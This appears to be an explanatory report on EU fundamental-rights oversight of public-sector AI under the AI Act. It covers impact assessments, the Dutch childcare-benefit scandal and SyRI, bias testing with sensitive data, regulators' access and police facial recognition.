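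The most common safeguard was having a human make the final decision. FRA warned that people may rely too much on a system's output. In most cases, it could not establish why an organisation had chosen a safeguard or whether the safeguard worked. One deployer used software to assess prisoners for risks such as reoffending or violence. The deployer cited two audits that had found no bias in the system's variables, but an expert told FRA that the system seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. The audits and the expert could both be right if the audits looked only at the variables and did not compare results by ethnic origin.

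### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system in one of the listed sensitive areas is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm. Under Article 6(3), a provider can claim this exemption if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or performs a preparatory task. But a system that profiles people, using personal data to evaluate them or predict their behaviour, is always high-risk.

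The exemption should not apply to the housing-benefit software, because the software profiles claimants. This holds even if the supplier calls its ranking preparatory on the grounds that inspectors make every decision. The exemption is more likely to cover software that only sorts scanned application forms.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption from high-risk classification, and FRA's interviews suggest that they will decide inconsistently. Interviewees who discussed the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. One said a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another said that safeguards had ruled out all risks. Neither is a ground for exemption. Providers must register their use of the exemption with a short explanation, but in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control they can leave out the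 explanation and the public cannot see the entry.

FRA mainly worries that a preparatory task can still determine the outcome of a case. It gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help identify their country of origin. If the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials may conclude that the applicant is lying. FRA wants the Commission to interpret the exemption narrowly, monitor its use and consider deleting any grounds for it that providers apply too broadly.

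A provider can also argue that its product is not AI. One recruitment company told FRA that the Act's definition encourages firms to say they only have "regression tools", which can be just as problematic. In FRA's policing simulation, for example, logistic regression sent every patrol to one of two identical districts.

### Trials of the method

Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, led the working group behind a model for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) that the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, presented in January 2025. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the model came with assessments of four real cases, and that the university said these assessments showed organisations could do without long checklists. Later in 2025, an APDCAT official said that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque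 Country were using the model as a reference.

On 7 October 2026 APDCAT released free software based on the model. The user describes the system, selects the affected rights, gives each one four risk ratings and adds safeguards, and the software then recalculates the risk. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

The four cases are evidence that organisations can carry out a FRIA with expert help, but not that doing so prevents harm. FRA cites a pilot of a similar Dutch method in which some government organisations lacked the expertise for the process.

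### Objections

A common worry is that FRIAs will become box-ticking. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* reports that the two organisations wrote their guide to turn the legal duty into meaningful governance rather than a formal exercise. But some people FRA interviewed wanted something close to box-ticking. Several asked for a checklist or questionnaire, and a deployer in education suggested that the EU offer an AI service to interview staff and write the assessment for them.

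Since 2020 FRA has held that nobody can automate compliance with fundamental rights, because each use needs its own examination, but that assessments can still follow a common structure. How well such assessments work will depend on what evidence they require. An official can answer "yes" to "Have you considered discrimination?" without doing anything, whereas filling in the city's table requires running a test. In 2020 FRA asked for this kind of evidence, with false positives and false negatives reported separately for as many groups as possible.

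Another objection is that assessments take too much work. Someone working on public benefits told FRA that their organisation was "somewhat drowning" in well-meaning guidelines and regulations. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan website for data protection officers, combines the two assessments and runs to 64 pages. Organisations can save work by reusing earlier assessments and by ruling out irrelevant rights at the start. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, says that assessing these risks is "good for business", and several interviewees expected the AI Act to lead to better products, but these are expectations rather than measured savings. A more convincing reply is that people are harmed when nobody assesses the risks, as parents were in the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal. One expert told FRA that if the authorities had asked whether the system violated fundamental rights,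 they would probably not have gone ahead.

A harder objection is that the body carrying out the assessment usually wants the system. A city that has already signed a contract has an incentive to rate the risks as low. FRA accepts this, and says that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise. It also encourages organisations to consult affected groups and outside experts. An outsider might never have learned that the city suspends payments, which is a reason to leave the first assessment with the deployer, as long as others can check it.

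Finally, harm to a right is difficult to score. Only a court can decide whether a violation has occurred, so an assessor has to estimate how severe and how likely one would be. A Canadian government tool that FRA described in 2020 gives points for the answers to more than 50 questions and publishes a final score. In any single score, good results on some rights can hide a bad result on another. If the city rated the risks to privacy and remedies at 1 out of 4 each and the risk of discrimination at 4, the average would be only 2.

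*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers, which is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numbers or averaging across rights. This keeps the discrimination problem visible, but choosing a level still takes judgement. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether six weeks without housing benefit is medium or high harm. If they write down their reasons, a claimant or a court can at least challenge those reasons.

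## Access to data and oversight of AI in public administration

Claimants and courts can challenge an organisation's reasons only if someone outside it can find out how the system works. FRA draws on two Dutch cases in which outsiders had very different levels of access.

### The childcare-benefit scandal and SyRI

In the childcare-benefit scandal, the Dutch tax authorities used a model that scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament spent years exposing the wrongful accusations. The Dutch data protection authority then used its legal powers to examine how the tax authorities had used the data, and concluded in July 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The algorithm was only part of the cause. The tax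 authorities also made parents repay the whole benefit over small mistakes, which FRA's short account of the scandal leaves out.

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined government records, such as those on income, benefits, debts and housing, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil-rights groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so the court could not check whether it singled out people with low incomes or an immigration background. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, and nobody knows how many residents it wrongly flagged.

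A regulator with the power to demand files identified the discriminatory input. The judges in The Hague had only the information the government chose to give them, but they could still stop SyRI because its secrecy was itself a legal defect.

### Testing for bias without sensitive data

The tax authorities recorded nationality in their files, but many authorities do not record ethnic origin or religion. In a 2024 lecture, Reichel quoted a Dutch official who had told FRA that without sensitive data "it is impossible to check if you are profiling on that basis". He also noted in his slides that interviewees were convinced their systems did not discriminate, which those without the data could not have known.

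The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In 2022, FRA identified explicit consent and a substantial public interest with a basis in EU or national law as two broad exceptions. The GDPR did not mention testing for bias, so it was unclear how far such testing was lawful. Sex and age are not special categories, so it is much easier to test for bias related to them.

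An auditor can try using neighbourhoods instead. Suppose North is 60% minority and South 40%, and software flags 20% of minority claimants and 5% of majority claimants in both places. It will flag 14% of all claimants in North and 11% in South. An auditor with only these two figures might dismiss the gap as small, although minority claimants are four times as likely to be flagged. She could work out the true rates only by assuming that the software treats each group the same way in both neighbourhoods, which is part of what she is supposed to find out.

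FRA recommended allowing the use of sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect discrimination, with safeguards and a clear legal basis. It supported Article 10(5) of the proposed AI Act, which offered such a basis, and asked for guidance on using proxies and on which protected characteristics to cover. The final Act kept Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems.

That article no longer exists. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, deleted it and moved its content to a new Article 4a. An organisation that relies on Article 4a must:

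- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit reuse, and protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
- restrict access to authorised people and keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed them.

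Article 4a also covers deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, the European Parliament and Council point out that deployers can cause bias too, and give the example of tools that score applications for public permits. The city that wants to rank housing-benefit claims could therefore run its own test for ethnic bias instead of relying on its supplier, but the extension does not require it to. The city would still need to obtain the data for the test.

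The ban on access by other parties prevents leaks, but it also makes independent checking harder. If the city hired a university to audit the software, Article 4a would not clearly allow the city to share the ethnic data with the university.

### The privacy objection

The childcare-benefit scandal is also an argument against collecting more data. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authorities had kept unnecessary records of Dutch citizens' second nationality. An office that holds a list of its claimants' religions can misuse it or lose it to hackers, and a later government may want to use it for another purpose. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers to limit the wider permission to cases where the risk of harm was serious enough.

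FRA acknowledges the danger and therefore insists on strict necessity. The objection is stronger against a permanent register than against a single test on a sample. The city could ask 2,000 randomly chosen claimants about their ethnic origin, keep the answers from inspectors, compare the error rates and then delete the answers. However, people may not feel free to refuse a request from the office that pays their rent, and those who do refuse may differ from those who answer. A statistical office could run the survey instead, but it would need legal authority to link the answers to the software's output.

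### What an outside assessor needs

Reichel's 2024 slides list the information that someone assessing an AI system should have:

- its purpose, context and legal basis;
- the harm that false positives and false negatives could do;
- the technology;
- a description of the data, including gaps;
- its accuracy, with tests across groups;
- the predictors that influence the result most.

The list is short enough that an official could ask for all of it in a letter. In the childcare case, asking about predictors should have revealed that nationality was one of them, but in the SyRI case, the government withheld the predictors.

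Suppliers often treat such details as trade secrets. FRA found that even the language models it could adapt for its speech experiment were hard to assess because they came without full documentation or bias tests. When an assessor can run a system but not look inside it, FRA suggests changing only the protected characteristic and comparing the outputs, as it did in the speech experiment. This detects direct discrimination, but it misses discrimination by a system that never receives the characteristic and relies on a proxy, so the assessor also has to vary names, postcodes and other likely proxies.

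Researchers have a stronger right of access to online platforms than to public authorities. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks, including discrimination. FRA wanted researchers to be able to use it "without bureaucratic obstacles". The detailed rules for such requests took effect only in October 2025, and that December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Article 40 does not cover public authorities such as benefits offices, and the AI Act has no equivalent. FRA also found that language researchers avoid sharing data, often because they misunderstand data protection law, and it asked the EU's data protection bodies for clearer guidance.

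### From a complaint to an inspection

Reichel's March 2026 slides set out the AI Act's provisions on oversight. If the rules on high-risk systems applied in full, the supplier of the invented city's software would have written technical documentation, the system would have kept logs, and a trained person would have supervised its use. A lone parent who thought the software had wrongly flagged her could ask the city to explain the software's role in a decision that seriously affected her. She could also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It can demand the training data and, as a last resort, the source code.

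Or she could go to an equality body, a public institution that helps victims of discrimination. Under Article 77 of the 2024 Act, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can obtain the documentation of a high-risk system if they need it for their work. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone has broken the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that requests for documents go through that authority, so a body planning to use Article 77 should check the amended wording.

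This is more than the plaintiffs in the SyRI case had, but each step depends on the one before. If the supplier never tested for ethnic bias, the equality body will receive a file without those results.

Human supervisors may not provide effective oversight either. A French official told FRA that there was a risk of "too much trust in the machine". Amnesty International reported in 2021 that Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims with high scores did not learn why the model had given those scores. Without an explanation, a reviewer can only assess the claim from scratch or assume that there was a good reason for the score.

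According to Reichel's 2024 slides, the organisations FRA interviewed knew that people had a right to complain but had received few complaints. Few complaints do not necessarily mean that the systems work well, because people may not know that an AI system assessed them. Some organisations were unsure which body oversaw their AI.

Regulators need staff who can read a model's documentation and design a test. In 2022 FRA told equality bodies to employ specialists and work with data protection authorities. FRA's announcement *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (2026) says that police, prosecutors and data protection authorities still need clearer guidance, training and more resources. The underlying report, *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026), covers the EU's data protection rules for police and criminal justice in all member states.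 It does not measure skill in auditing AI. But the AI Act relies on data protection authorities, or equally independent bodies, to supervise high-risk systems in policing and migration, so they are taking on technical work while short of resources for their existing duties.

The 2026 amendments also divide supervision between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The Office supervises the provider of most AI systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, while national authorities supervise the public bodies that use them. If the city bought a claims assistant from a large AI company, a complaint about it could involve both regulators. The national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate the provider, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Systems provided by police and border authorities remain under national supervision. Even if a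 regulator proves a breach, it may be unable to fine the city, because each member state decides how far fines apply to its public bodies.

### FRA's requests and the final law

FRA published its 2022 opinions while Parliament and the member states were negotiating the AI Act. The table compares some of those opinions with the Act as it now stands.

| FRA's request in 2022 | What the law provides |
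|---|---|
| Providers and users should assess systems regularly, including for feedback loops | Providers must reduce biased feedback in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Deployers must monitor high-risk systems but have no general duty to test them for bias |
| Users should assess predictive policing before and during use | A ban on predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits, and high-risk duties for some other tools that assess individuals. Purely place-based tools fall outside both |
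| A clear legal basis for using sensitive data, with guidance on proxies and protected grounds | A legal basis for providers, since extended to deployers. The article names no proxies or grounds |
| Companies and public bodies should share what oversight bodies need to assess bias | Article 77, for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas |
| Mandatory discrimination assessments for speech detection | No high-risk duties for ordinary content moderation. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess risks to fundamental rights |

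The largest gap concerns place-based policing, the kind FRA simulated. If a police force buys software that ranks neighbourhoods without profiling individuals, the AI Act requires no technical documentation, no fundamental rights impact assessment and no access for an equality body. Lawmakers understandably treated predictions about people as the greater danger, since a prediction about a named person can lead straight to a search or an arrest. But patrols that follow a map can also discriminate, because neighbourhood can act as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Other bans on discrimination still apply to the police, but residents would have to prove a breach without the technical documentation or impact assessment.

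The matches in the table do not prove that FRA persuaded anyone. The Commission had included the provision on sensitive data in its April 2021 proposal, 20 months before FRA's report came out. Now that the Act is in force, FRA has a formal advisory role as a permanent member of the Act's Advisory Forum.

### The new timetable

When Reichel spoke in Vienna in March 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas were due to start in August 2026, as his timeline showed. The July amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

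The high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. So if the city buys its software in 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged, it could use the software for about three years before the rules apply.

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervision. This is a fair argument, because suppliers cannot easily follow standards that do not exist, and documentation is of limited use if no regulator is ready to read it. But public authorities already use these systems, and the people they assess will wait longer for the protections. Judged by what FRA asked for in 2022, the amendments make it easier to test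 for bias lawfully but postpone the duties that would require organisations to do so.

### Police and remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with those in a database. In 2019 FRA found few examples of EU police forces using live facial recognition. By the time it published a report on remote identification on 30 September 2026, police in a growing number of member states were using the technology or considering it. The next day, McConvey reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy had started using it.

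Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using biometric systems to identify people in public spaces in real time, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent a serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police need a national law that permits it, approval from a judge or independent authority, and a fundamental rights impact assessment, with some leeway in emergencies.

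According to the summary on FRA's *Artificial intelligence and big data* page, the agency wants a comprehensive legal basis, independent oversight and an impact assessment in place before police use the technology. The legal basis should define the purposes of use and set limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies and political gatherings. The agency interviewed police and other experts, observed police work and surveyed the public in selected countries. By observing police, researchers can see how officers respond to an alert, which they cannot learn from documents, but police forces must agree to let them in. Reichel's 2024 slides mention cooperation with Europol, the EU's police agency.

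An invented example shows why somebody has to check the alerts. A camera scans 100,000 passers-by, 20 of whom the police are looking for. It recognises 18 of them and wrongly matches one in every thousand of the others, or about 100 people. Roughly 85% of the alerts are then wrong, even though the system classifies about 99.9% of passers-by correctly. To find out whether the wrongly matched people come disproportionately from one ethnic group, the police would need to record the ethnic origin of people they had no reason to stop.
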